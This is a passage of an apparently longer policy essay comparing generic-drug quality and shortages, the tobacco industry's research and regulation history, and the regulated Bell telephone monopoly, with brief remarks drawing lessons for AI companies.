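A company that wants to sell a generic must show the FDA that its copy contains the same active ingredient as the original and delivers it to the body in the same way, but it doesn't have to repeat the original's large clinical trials. Pharmacists and hospitals treat approved versions as interchangeable, so sellers compete almost entirely on price.

US hospitals usually buy through purchasing groups, which negotiate for thousands of members. Some of the groups' contracts let them drop a supplier as soon as a competitor offers a lower price. In KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*, business professor Anthony Sardella estimates that the average net price of generics fell by more than half between 2016 and 2022. In the same article, the head of the main generics trade group, who has a stake in the issue, says manufacturers lose money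 on about half of their products.

Price competition would do less damage if buyers could see quality. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, explains that two companies can make the same drug in different ways, one with trained staff and good equipment and the other with neither. Wosińska and Fox (2024) report in *Tackling the Cancer Drug Shortage* that a single production line for generics may make as many as 50 products a year. Staff must clean the line thoroughly between products. A company that skimps on cleaning saves money immediately, and nobody may ever trace a contaminated vial back to that decision.

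When a hospital buys a generic drug, all it knows about the drug's quality is that the FDA lets the factory operate. FDA inspectors check for a minimum standard and don't measure how far a factory exceeds it. Buyers usually can't find out which factory made a drug, because companies and the FDA treat that as confidential. So a manufacturer that spends more on quality can't prove it to buyers or charge extra for it.

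### What the FDA found about shortages

Shortages are a rough sign of poor quality, because a factory often has to stop production when something goes wrong. The FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) examined 163 drugs that first ran short between 2013 and 2017. They were mostly old and cheap. The median drug had been on the market for almost 35 years and cost $8.73 per pill or injection. For 62% of the drugs, the shortage followed a manufacturing or quality problem. Higher demand accounted for 12%, and for 18% the FDA didn't know the reason.

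The task force behind the study blamed low profits, the difficulty of restarting production, and a market that does not reward good quality management. Manufacturers that invest in preventing breakdowns get no better price, while those that let their equipment age risk little more than a temporary loss of some sales and reputation.

FDA economists also compared the 163 drugs with similar drugs that had stayed in supply. For 86 of them, revenue had been falling by 12.9% a year before the shortage, against 3.3% for the comparison drugs. Their prices had been falling too, while the comparison drugs' prices rose. The other 77, about half, showed no such decline, so falling prices can't explain their shortages. Low prices still might explain them, but this comparison can't test that because the economists had matched the drugs on price.

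Those 77 drugs tended to come from factories that brought in an unusually small share of their company's revenue, although the pattern was no longer statistically significant when the economists used only the drugs with the best data. Perhaps managers neglect a minor factory even when the company is doing well.

Quality problems are still the most common cause of shortages, but their share has fallen. The FDA attributed 42% of new shortages from 2022 to 2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays, and 32% to increased demand, according to *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026).

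### Indian and American versions of the same drug

Shortages show that factories break down, but not whether bad drugs reach patients. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by In Joon Noh and colleagues, looks for evidence that they do. The FDA won't disclose where drugs are made, so Noh's team took factory identification numbers from a public database of drug labels. They used FDA approval numbers to link each drug to reports of patients who had died, gone to hospital or become disabled after taking it.

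The researchers matched drugs from the United States with drugs from emerging economies, almost all from India, for a total of 2,443 drugs. The drugs in each pair had the same active ingredient and form and were taken the same way. After adjusting for sales volume and other factors, the researchers found 54% more reports of serious adverse events for the Indian versions, according to the Kelley School of Business, where one of them works. Older drugs accounted for the gap.

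The researchers think older drugs did worse because their prices keep falling, which pushes manufacturers to cut costs. This is plausible, and the age pattern is the study's most useful result for the question of profit. Indian factories face the same inspectors whether they make old or new drugs, so weak inspection alone wouldn't obviously explain the pattern. But the researchers didn't observe any manufacturer's margins, and older drugs may also come from older factories or different companies.

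The measure of harm is also weak. Anyone can report a bad reaction, and a report doesn't establish that the drug caused it. Ball, a co-author, is right that random errors in the reports would hide a difference between countries and could not create one. But the gap could still be misleading if Indian versions went to sicker patients, or if their sellers passed on more of the complaints they received. Many pills from American factories contain imported ingredients, so the comparison mostly concerns the last stage of production.

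John Gray, another co-author, says the problem is one of regulatory oversight, and that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones. Wosińska and Fox add that most shortages of generic injectables have historically begun in American factories.

### The cisplatin shortage

Cisplatin and carboplatin are old chemotherapy drugs that doctors use to treat as many as 500,000 new cancer cases a year in the United States. In 2022 more than half of the US supply of both came from one factory near Ahmedabad, owned by the Indian company Intas. Cisplatin cost as little as $6 a dose.

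FDA inspectors arrived at an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory on 22 November 2022 and found bags of torn-up quality records under a stairwell and on a truck outside. The FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), a warning letter to the company, also describes an analyst who destroyed records by pouring acid into a bin. Another analyst weighed the same samples several times and didn't report all the results. While checking for microbes around a batch of carboplatin, laboratory staff counted two merged colonies as one, although they turned out to be different species. The factory had recorded no unacceptable results from its most sensitive sterile areas in almost three years.

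Intas had known about some of this for years. Its own 2018 review had identified equipment that needed better controls, and in May 2019 FDA inspectors had reported similar problems, which Intas had promised to fix. *FDA warning letters address CGMP, clinical study plan failures* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that when inspectors visited a second Intas factory in May 2023, they found that Intas had manipulated counts of particles and defects to keep products within limits.

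Intas voluntarily stopped production at the first factory after the inspection. The FDA declared a shortage of cisplatin in February 2023 and of carboplatin in April. Other manufacturers raised output but couldn't replace half the market. In a June survey of academic cancer centres, 93% couldn't get enough carboplatin and 70% couldn't get enough cisplatin. One Virginia clinic cut some patients' carboplatin to 60% of the best dose. Speculators charged as much as $345 for a bottle of carboplatin that normally sold for $30. Peters, Stabenow and Slotkin (2023), three members of Congress, wrote to the FDA that one buyer had paid 50 times the usual price for cisplatin.

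The harm to patients was smaller than doctors had feared. *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths* (Raeke, 2024) describes a study of 11,797 adults with advanced cancer. Use of the two drugs fell by 2.7% over the year and by 15.1% at the worst point, but death rates didn't change over a typical follow-up of about eight months. Doctors had switched many patients to other treatments, some costing thousands of dollars more per dose. The study did not cover curable cancers, for which doctors had reserved much of the remaining supply. The cisplatin shortage ended in June 2024.

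Low prices help explain why one cheap producer supplied half the country, and why equipment that needed upgrading in 2018 still had problems in 2022. They don't explain everything the inspectors found. One laboratory instrument could already save its results electronically, but staff weren't using the feature. Hiding a failed test also saves a company from throwing away the batch, which is worth more when the drug is expensive. Merck had high margins on Vioxx and still played down results that threatened its sales.

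### Would higher margins fix it?

The best evidence that higher prices would help comes from a cut in what Medicare paid for injected drugs. The 2003 law that barred Medicare from negotiating prices also reduced its payments to doctors for many of these drugs. Yurukoglu and colleagues (2017), whose work the FDA task force reviewed, found that shortages then rose most among drugs with many Medicare patients and among those with the largest payment cuts. Manufacturers didn't choose the cut, so this is better evidence than a comparison of cheap and expensive drugs. It shows that lower prices can make supply less reliable, although manufacturers may have reduced spare capacity rather than quality.

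An example with invented numbers shows why raising prices is an inefficient remedy. Suppose a careful factory spends $5 to make a vial and a careless one spends $4.50. There is a 10% chance each year that inspectors close the careless factory for the whole year. The table gives the average profit per vial of capacity.

| Situation | Careful factory | Careless factory |
|---|---|---|
| All vials sell for $6 | $1.00 | $1.35 |
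| All vials sell for $10 | $5.00 | $4.95 |
| All vials sell for $6, and the chance of closure rises to 35% | $1.00 | $0.98 |
| Buyers can recognise the careful factory and pay it $6.40 | $1.40 | $1.35 |

Carelessness is more profitable at $6 a vial but not at $10, because a closed factory would then lose so much profit, as the franchise-value argument predicts. But buyers pay $4 more per vial for an improvement that costs 50 cents. If inspectors never closed factories, a careless factory would earn 50 cents more per vial at any price, and extra profit would not improve quality. Extra profit also wouldn't make an AI company test its models more carefully if neither customers nor regulators could find out that it had skipped the tests.

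In practice, penalties are often mild. Wosińska compares the FDA to traffic police who can issue only $10 speeding tickets, because Congress tells the agency to avoid closing factories when a drug might run short. This policy protects large suppliers like Intas the most, since closing them would cause the worst shortages.

A 2024 draft from the Senate Finance Committee would pay hospitals to sign long-term contracts for certain generic injectables and keep a six-month reserve. It would also stop Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, from demanding rebates on many generics when their prices rise faster than inflation. Fox agrees that hospitals need to pay more, but objects that a long contract doesn't by itself make a manufacturer improve quality. The draft needs a way to check that the companies receiving the money are reliable.

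### More inspections, or visible ratings

For years the FDA inspected American factories without warning but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Notice gives a factory time to hide problems. Ball and colleagues compared the results of surprise inspections in an FDA trial in India with those of earlier, announced inspections at the same factories. The odds of the worst result were about three and a half times as high when inspectors came unannounced. However, the working paper compares inspections from different years, and some factories may have got worse in between.

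The FDA has since made more of its inspections in India and China unannounced. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, report that surprise visits rose from 47% of its India office's inspections in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the part of fiscal 2026 they cover, and from 19% to 61% in China. The number of inspectors is still a limit. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reports that the agency has 200 for human and animal drugs and plans to hire 45 more. Surprise inspections are probably worth having everywhere, but they won't be enough, because American factories were already subject to them when those factories caused most of the injectable shortages.

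A public quality rating would let buyers reward a good factory, which takes only a 40-cent premium in the example above. The FDA task force recommended a rating system in 2019. Ball and colleagues have since tested the idea on thousands of consumers and pharmacists, showing them drug labels with a country of origin and a rating of up to five stars. People preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. The choices were hypothetical, though, and patients rarely choose the brand of an injection. A hospital's purchasing group would also have to be willing to pay more for a higher-rated drug.

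The FDA's ratings are still experimental. In 2024 its assessors gave nine volunteer factories scores out of five in areas such as technical skill and management's commitment to quality. One factory scored between 2.2 and 2.7 in every area and another between 4.4 and 4.9, so the differences are large even among volunteers. Twum identifies the factories only by letter, so a hospital can't use the scores to choose a supplier. According to the Federal Register (2026), the 2026 round will take up to nine more volunteers, and each will receive its own scores in a report. A factory must have an acceptable result from its latest inspection to take part, which excludes the worst ones.

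## Cigarettes: high profits spent on doubt, and one company's support for regulation

American cigarette companies could have tested their products, tried to make them less harmful and advertised any improvement, whereas a generic drug maker has no way to prove to buyers that its factory is careful. The cigarette companies' profits would easily have covered the cost, but in 1953 most of them agreed not to compete on health. Over the next four decades they spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous.

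### Why cigarettes earned so much

Cigarettes are cheap to make, and nicotine keeps smokers buying them when the price goes up. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 4%, so a company profits from raising prices as long as its rivals do too. Smokers also tend to stay with one brand. By the 1950s six companies sold almost all American cigarettes, and a newcomer would have had to advertise on a huge scale to win their customers. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, which made entry even harder and saved the existing companies money.

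Cigarette profit margins are still high. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, now keeps around 60 cents of each dollar of cigarette revenue as operating profit, after paying excise taxes. These profits depend on people continuing to smoke and very little on new research, so the companies had a great deal to lose when scientists began linking cigarettes to lung cancer.

### The Frank Statement and the research council

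In 1953 researchers announced that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice had caused tumours. The presidents of five of the six big tobacco companies met that year to plan a response and took advice from John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt.

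On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the United States. They wrote that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business, believed their products were not harmful, and would pay for independent research. The committee they set up to fund this research later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

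Much of the evidence about the council comes from a lawsuit that the US government brought in 1999 under a racketeering law used mainly against organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months, with 246 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Kessler found that the companies had defrauded smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of fraud against the manufacturers in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a later Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, reports that the companies' lawyer told the appeal judges that they disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but were not challenging any of them.

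Kessler found that the companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when the Frank Statement appeared. They still maintained for more than 40 years that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that this gave smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing.

The council spent more than $300 million on research that was supposed to settle whether smoking was dangerous, according to one of its reports, cited by the Minnesota Daily. The companies spent about twice as much, over $600 million, on the Tobacco Institute, a separate body that used advertisements, pamphlets and press releases to deny the danger.

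A board of outside scientists chose most of the council's ordinary grants, and many went to capable researchers. In *The Cigarette Century* (2007), the historian Allan Brandt, who testified for the government, argues that this work mostly concerned the basic biology of cancer and other diseases and seldom tested whether smoking caused them. The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that they had made the Frank Statement's pledges sincerely and had kept them through the council. Their argument has some merit, since the council did fund real science and the Surgeon General's reports cited some of it. But the companies could keep a promise to fund scientists while avoiding the question smokers wanted answered, which was whether smoking caused disease.

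Lawyers controlled another part of the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) describes "special projects" in the 1970s and 1980s, in which company lawyers bypassed the scientific board and picked researchers whose work might help in court. Both that story and a medical journal study, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), relied on files from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Lawyers also ran accounts outside the council. One paid expert witnesses from 1969 to 1989, often for congressional and regulatory matters, according to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*. The companies cited some of the resulting work as if it were independent.

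The companies' private descriptions are hard to reconcile with their public ones. A Philip Morris executive wrote that the council was set up as an industry "shield". British American Tobacco described the aim of a related international group as "defensive research aimed at throwing up a smoke screen".

On paper, all of this would have counted as safety spending, because a rich industry was paying outside scientists to study the risks of its product. To judge such a budget, for cigarettes or AI, an outsider needs to know who chooses the research questions and whether the researchers can publish unwelcome findings.

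### What the companies avoided learning

In *Pure Smoke*, Givelber (2005) used tobacco companies' internal documents to study how lawyers influenced the companies' research. In 1966 a lawyer advising American Tobacco warned its scientists against repeating earlier mouse experiments. The company had publicly dismissed those experiments, and she feared that a jury or Congress would treat repeating them as an admission that they were meaningful.

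Reynolds began animal research in 1965, in a laboratory that staff called the "mouse house", but closed it in 1970 and laid off the scientists. One of them said the company had not wanted to collect information that might damage it. Company officials said the council could do such work more efficiently.

By 1985 Reynolds's research on potential jurors showed that almost nothing would persuade them that cigarettes were harmless. Its lawyers recommended that the industry stop defending that position and concentrate on creating doubt about the other side's evidence.

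In the worked example at the start, liability for future accidents made a safety measure more valuable. Liability for past sales can instead discourage safety work, at least where a company thinks it can keep winning in court without it. Cigarette companies faced claims from people who had already smoked for decades. Research confirming the danger, or a new product that reduced it, could help those people win.

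### Liggett's safer cigarette

Liggett & Myers was the only large company that stayed out of the 1953 meeting. It secretly hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to repeat the mouse experiments, who got the same result. A 1954 memo described the idea as doing "something about changing cigarettes" if they did cause cancer. Over the following years, Liggett spent more than $15 million and tested over 200 additives, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*.

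The best candidate combined magnesium with traces of palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters. Liggett called the work Project XA, and the chemist James Mold led it. SourceWatch's *Palladium cigarette* reports that adding palladium nitrate to the tobacco made the smoke less likely to cause tumours and left no palladium in the bloodstream in tests.

A leading Liggett researcher said that the cigarette was ready for sale in 1979, when the company dropped it on lawyers' advice. Jones Day, a law firm working for Reynolds, later wrote in an internal report that Liggett had cancelled its plans because of "fear of litigation and pressure exerted by its competitors", and had used its patent to keep the invention from others. It is striking that a rival's lawyers wrote this, although part of their job was to anticipate what smokers could argue in court. Mold testified that Liggett's president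 told him someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it sold the cigarette, but this evidence is second-hand.

The case that rivals agreed not to compete on health is stronger. At the 1953 meeting, the presidents agreed that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee, made up of company chief executives, later stressed the need for "a united front" and warned that a company pursuing its own interest, particularly in advertising, would leave everyone vulnerable. The Jamaica Observer (2009) reported that government lawyers called the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement". Givelber notes that the companies often broke it when developing products.

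Kessler did not accept the whole charge. She found no proof that the companies had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But the 1953 agreement could still have discouraged safer cigarettes, because a company that can't advertise a cigarette as safer has little commercial reason to develop one, even if nobody orders its scientists to stop.

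Companies also had their own reasons to avoid health claims. A claim for one brand would suggest that the company's other brands were dangerous, and it might bring cigarettes under the FDA's control as drugs. XA might also have done little good. In 2001 Liggett's parent company launched Omni, another cigarette that used palladium. Few people bought it, and researchers found that switching smokers to it reduced their exposure to carcinogens only modestly.

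Reynolds complicates the claim that market concentration suppresses safety work. In 1988, a few years after losing the market lead to Philip Morris, it test-marketed Premier, which heated tobacco without burning it. The project reportedly cost more than $300 million. Smokers disliked the taste, the American Medical Association pressed the FDA to regulate Premier as a drug device, and Reynolds withdrew it within months. So a concentrated industry did sometimes pay for safer products, mainly when one company hoped to take customers from another. But the companies together suppressed the information that would have given smokers a reason to buy those products.

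### The 1998 settlement and who paid for it

In the 1990s, states began suing cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett, by then down to about 2% of the market, settled first. In 1997 it admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal documents. It had little future profit to protect, and the lawsuits could have bankrupted it. Judge Kessler later found Liggett not liable, unlike its larger rivals.

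The four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states in November 1998. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to keep paying after that, and to limit their marketing. They also had to close the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. In return, the states dropped their claims.

Smokers paid most of the settlement, which came to about $8 billion a year, or roughly 40 cents on each pack then sold. Philip Morris and Reynolds raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as the deal was signed. They could do this because each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells now, not on what it did in the past. The payments work like a tax on every pack, so all the companies could raise prices together. A fixed fine would have been harder to pass on, because a company that raised its prices to cover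 it would have lost customers to any rival that owed less.

New companies had not signed the settlement and owed nothing under it, so the states passed laws requiring any company outside it to put a similar sum per pack into escrow, a locked account, for 25 years in case the state later sued. A new company had to do this even if it had never deceived anyone. If the companies that signed lost too much of the market to outsiders, a state that had failed to enforce its escrow law could lose part of its settlement money. Small companies that joined the settlement early paid nothing on sales up to roughly their existing market share, but had to pay on anything above it, which discouraged them from growing.

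In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer analysed these arrangements, mainly a national settlement that the companies negotiated in 1997 but Congress never passed. They estimated that it would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year and brought the government about $13 billion, with smokers paying the difference. They considered the November 1998 agreement equally flawed, and warned that such deals could lead to collusion in other industries. Agreeing privately to raise prices by 45 cents would have been a crime, but a settlement let the companies do much the same with the states' approval.

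The escrow laws can be defended on the grounds that, without them, new companies could have sold cheap cigarettes to more people and then closed before anyone became ill and sued. The higher prices also reduced smoking, which was probably the settlement's biggest benefit. The laws didn't keep all competitors out, either. Companies outside the agreement grew from under 1% of the market in 1997 to several per cent by 2003, partly by using a loophole that let them recover much of the escrow money early.

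The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing against a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt, and more than 30 states supported its request for a smaller bond.

The companies began to evade the settlement's restrictions almost immediately, according to the appeals court that reviewed Kessler's ruling. In 2005, midway through the trial, appeal judges blocked the government's claim for $280 billion of past profits, ruling that the racketeering law allowed civil remedies only against future fraud. Government lawyers then asked for a $130 billion programme to help people stop smoking, but political appointees at the Justice Department cut the request to $10 billion. Kessler concluded that she couldn't order even the smaller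 programme. Her order banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", required the companies to publish corrective statements and barred them from re-creating the bodies that the settlement had closed. After further appeals, the corrections first appeared in newspapers in 2017, eleven years after her ruling.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Around the same time, Philip Morris changed its position and began asking Congress for FDA regulation. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, stayed opposed. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009.

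Rivals complained that limits on advertising would make it harder to catch up with Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes and whose Marlboro brand had more than 40% of the market. Opponents nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Under the law, cigarettes on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market, while newer ones needed the FDA's permission. A company that wanted to claim its product was less harmful had to prove it to the agency, at considerable expense. The law also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris's support for the law fits George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors, which critics now accuse AI companies of doing.

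Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found a somewhat different motive in the company's internal documents. *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005) reports that managers worried about the company's terrible reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. They hoped regulation would make the company look responsible and help it in court. Within weeks of the law's passage, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard all cited it when they asked the court to overturn part of the racketeering judgment. They argued that further fraud was now unlikely, but the court refused.

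The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and most other health groups backed the law anyway. They argued that it would give the FDA powers no American agency had ever held over cigarettes, whatever Philip Morris hoped to get out of it. These powers were stronger than the voluntary rules the industry had preferred elsewhere. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, that shows companies knew voluntary agreements didn't work but promoted them to head off binding rules and win access to governments.

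The 2009 law also makes cigarette companies pay the full cost of the FDA's tobacco centre, now about $700 million a year. Congress set the amounts in the law, so the industry doesn't negotiate new targets with the agency every five years as drug companies do.

### What happened after 2009

The FDA has used its new powers, including against large companies. In 2015 it ordered Reynolds to stop selling four cigarette products because the company hadn't shown that they raised no new health concerns compared with older products. But the rules that would have threatened the most revenue have mostly stalled. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours at once but exempted menthol, which accounts for more than a quarter of the market. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The agency first proposed a limit on nicotine that month, more than 15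 years after Congress authorised one.

The companies also found ways around some of the rules and sued to block others. When the law stopped them from calling cigarettes "light", they switched to colours such as gold and silver, and nearly all smokers in a later survey could still find their usual brand easily. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued over large picture warnings and won in 2012. When the FDA issued new picture warnings in 2020, the companies sued again, and this time Philip Morris brought its own case.

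The share of American adults who smoke fell from 20.6% in 2009 to 11.6% in 2022, but the rate was already falling before the law, and taxes, e-cigarettes and changing habits all contributed. Marlboro's share of the shrinking market stayed a little above 40%, much as the rivals had predicted. E-cigarettes are a better test of whether the law keeps out new companies, because hundreds of small companies wanted to sell them. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised products from only four companies, three of them owned by cigarette makers. Small companies and Chinese manufacturers sold huge numbers of e-cigarettes without permission, so the law mainly kept out companies that obeyed it.

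Philip Morris probably supported the law out of self-interest, but the law still brought more oversight than Americans had before. Its weakness is that the FDA must write a separate rule for each major restriction, which gives companies another chance to fight it.

They can do so fairly cheaply. The industry's federal lobbying spending peaked at around $70 million in 1998, when Congress was considering the national settlement, and has since been a few tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than the drug industry's. Lobbying reports leave out election spending. In the 2024 campaign, a subsidiary of Reynolds, which makes the leading menthol brand, gave $10 million to the main super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) supporting Donald Trump. Nobody has shown that the donation led to the withdrawal of the menthol ban.

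## The Bell telephone monopoly: reliability, research and safety as an argument against rivals

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all of the American telephone network under regulation that limited what it could earn. Unlike Philip Morris, which came to regulation late, AT&T had built its whole business on being regulated. Its network was very reliable, and its laboratories produced some of the century's most important inventions. AT&T also spent decades warning regulators that other companies' equipment would damage the network, usually with little evidence.

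### How the monopoly made its money

AT&T and its subsidiaries made up the Bell System. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Its operating companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. Bell had to serve any customer who made a reasonable request. In return it faced few competitors, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on its investment:

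allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators allow a return of 8%, and Bell spends $100 million on backup equipment that will last 20 years. In the first year, customers pay $5 million for depreciation and $8 million for the return. If investors would have accepted 7%, shareholders gain an extra $1 million that year. Bell could add the cost of the equipment to telephone bills, whereas a generic drug maker that spends more on its factory may not recover the money.

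The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this kind of regulation encourages a company to use more capital than it needs. Bell profited from spare capacity and sturdy equipment, but also from some waste. Regulators could refuse to count an extravagant investment, but they knew much less about telephone equipment than AT&T did. Bell also owned the telephones in people's homes and paid to repair them, which gave it another reason to make them last.

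Bell Labs, the research subsidiary, had similarly secure funding. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes a levy on the operating companies' revenue, approved by state regulators, that supported research for almost six decades. In 1982 these companies paid Bell Labs $464.5 million for fundamental research and systems engineering, according to Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues. Western Electric paid separately for designing particular products, work that took up 60% of the Labs' budget in 1979.

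The Bell System spent only 2% to 3% of its revenue on research and development between 1966 and 1982, compared with the 18% that large drug makers spend. But its revenue was enormous, and Bell Labs grew from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. Researchers there invented the transistor and the solar cell, and did basic science with no obvious use in telephones.

For several decades, AT&T expected each of its switches, the machines that connect calls, to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year (Kuhn 1997, *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*). About half of the software in a telephone switch was for detecting and correcting errors. Customers couldn't choose a cheaper, less reliable service, so it is hard to know whether they wanted to pay for this much reliability.

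Bell's customers also waited a long time for new products. Bolter and colleagues note that Bell first offered coloured telephones in 1955, almost 30 years after smaller telephone companies did. Bell had little to gain from hurrying, because its customers could not switch to another company.

Bell's profits were secure, but regulators kept them below what an unregulated monopoly could have earned. Its record is therefore better evidence for the value of guaranteed cost recovery than of high profits.

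### The 1956 settlement

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep them together. Its secretary wrote to the attorney general that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm, and the final settlement in January 1956 closely followed AT&T's suggestions. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge.

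Watzinger and colleagues used the settlement to test whether Bell's patents had held back other inventors. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1949. Citations to the two groups rose and fell together until 1954. From 1955, when companies could see the settlement coming, until 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6% for large, older companies. Citations from four big electrical companies that already had access to the patents did not change, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies is unlikely to explain the increase.

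In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Free patents were of little use to a telephone maker while Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but this is good evidence that Bell's patents had slowed inventors in other industries. The evidence about telephones is less direct. The lack of any increase is what one would expect if Bell was shutting out rivals, but the researchers couldn't observe what those rivals would have invented otherwise.

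### Hush-A-Phone

Bell's terms of service barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company hadn't supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. Bell told shops and customers that the device broke its rules, and in 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service.

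The telephone companies' only claim of physical harm was that the cup was clumsy and would cause people to leave the telephone off the hook more often. The FCC found this objection "largely conjectural" but still sided with Bell in 1955, because the device could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear. At its most private setting, it reduced the sound by up to 13 decibels, which cuts its power to about a twentieth.

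The D.C. Circuit overturned this decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that a caller could muffle the sound just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which Bell did not object to, and that in either case only the two people on the call would notice. They ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

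The judges also thought it unfair that Bell could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. The FCC had taken more than four years to decide the case after hearing the final arguments, and while the case lasted, Bell benefited almost as much from an unproven warning as it would have from a proven one.

### Carterfone

The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T rewrote its terms but still forbade devices that connected its network to another communications system. Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling such a device, the Carterfone, in 1959. It had a cradle for an ordinary telephone handset and passed sound between the handset and a two-way radio, so a worker on an oil rig could talk to someone at home. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications'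 *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter sued, and the court sent the technical questions to the FCC.

AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Both arguments applied to outside equipment in general, and neither showed that the Carterfone had damaged anything. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, a senior FCC official, demanded that AT&T explain exactly how its network would be damaged. The FCC had accepted much weaker arguments in the 1940s and 1950s.

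The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found that the device met a need and didn't harm the network. The FCC struck down AT&T's whole ban on outside equipment and ruled that it had been unlawful from the start. AT&T said it hadn't known that the Carterfone was harmless, but the FCC considered this irrelevant because AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects. AT&T could still block equipment that caused real harm and set reasonable technical standards. If AT&T later improved the network, owners of outside equipment would have to upgrade their equipment or stop using it.

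AT&T's next set of terms allowed outside equipment, but usually only if it was connected through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. According to an FCC order, AT&T also insisted on providing the part that sent signals to the network, such as an ordinary telephone dial. So a customer still couldn't buy a telephone from another company and simply plug it in.

AT&T's worry had a technical basis. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that badly made equipment could send dangerous voltages down the line or disturb other people's calls. But the panel thought that standards and certification could protect the network as well as AT&T's devices could. In 1973 state regulators examined 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had already reduced the quality of service. Their data came from AT&T, which, according to History of Computer Communications,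 hoped to have the Carterfone decision reversed.

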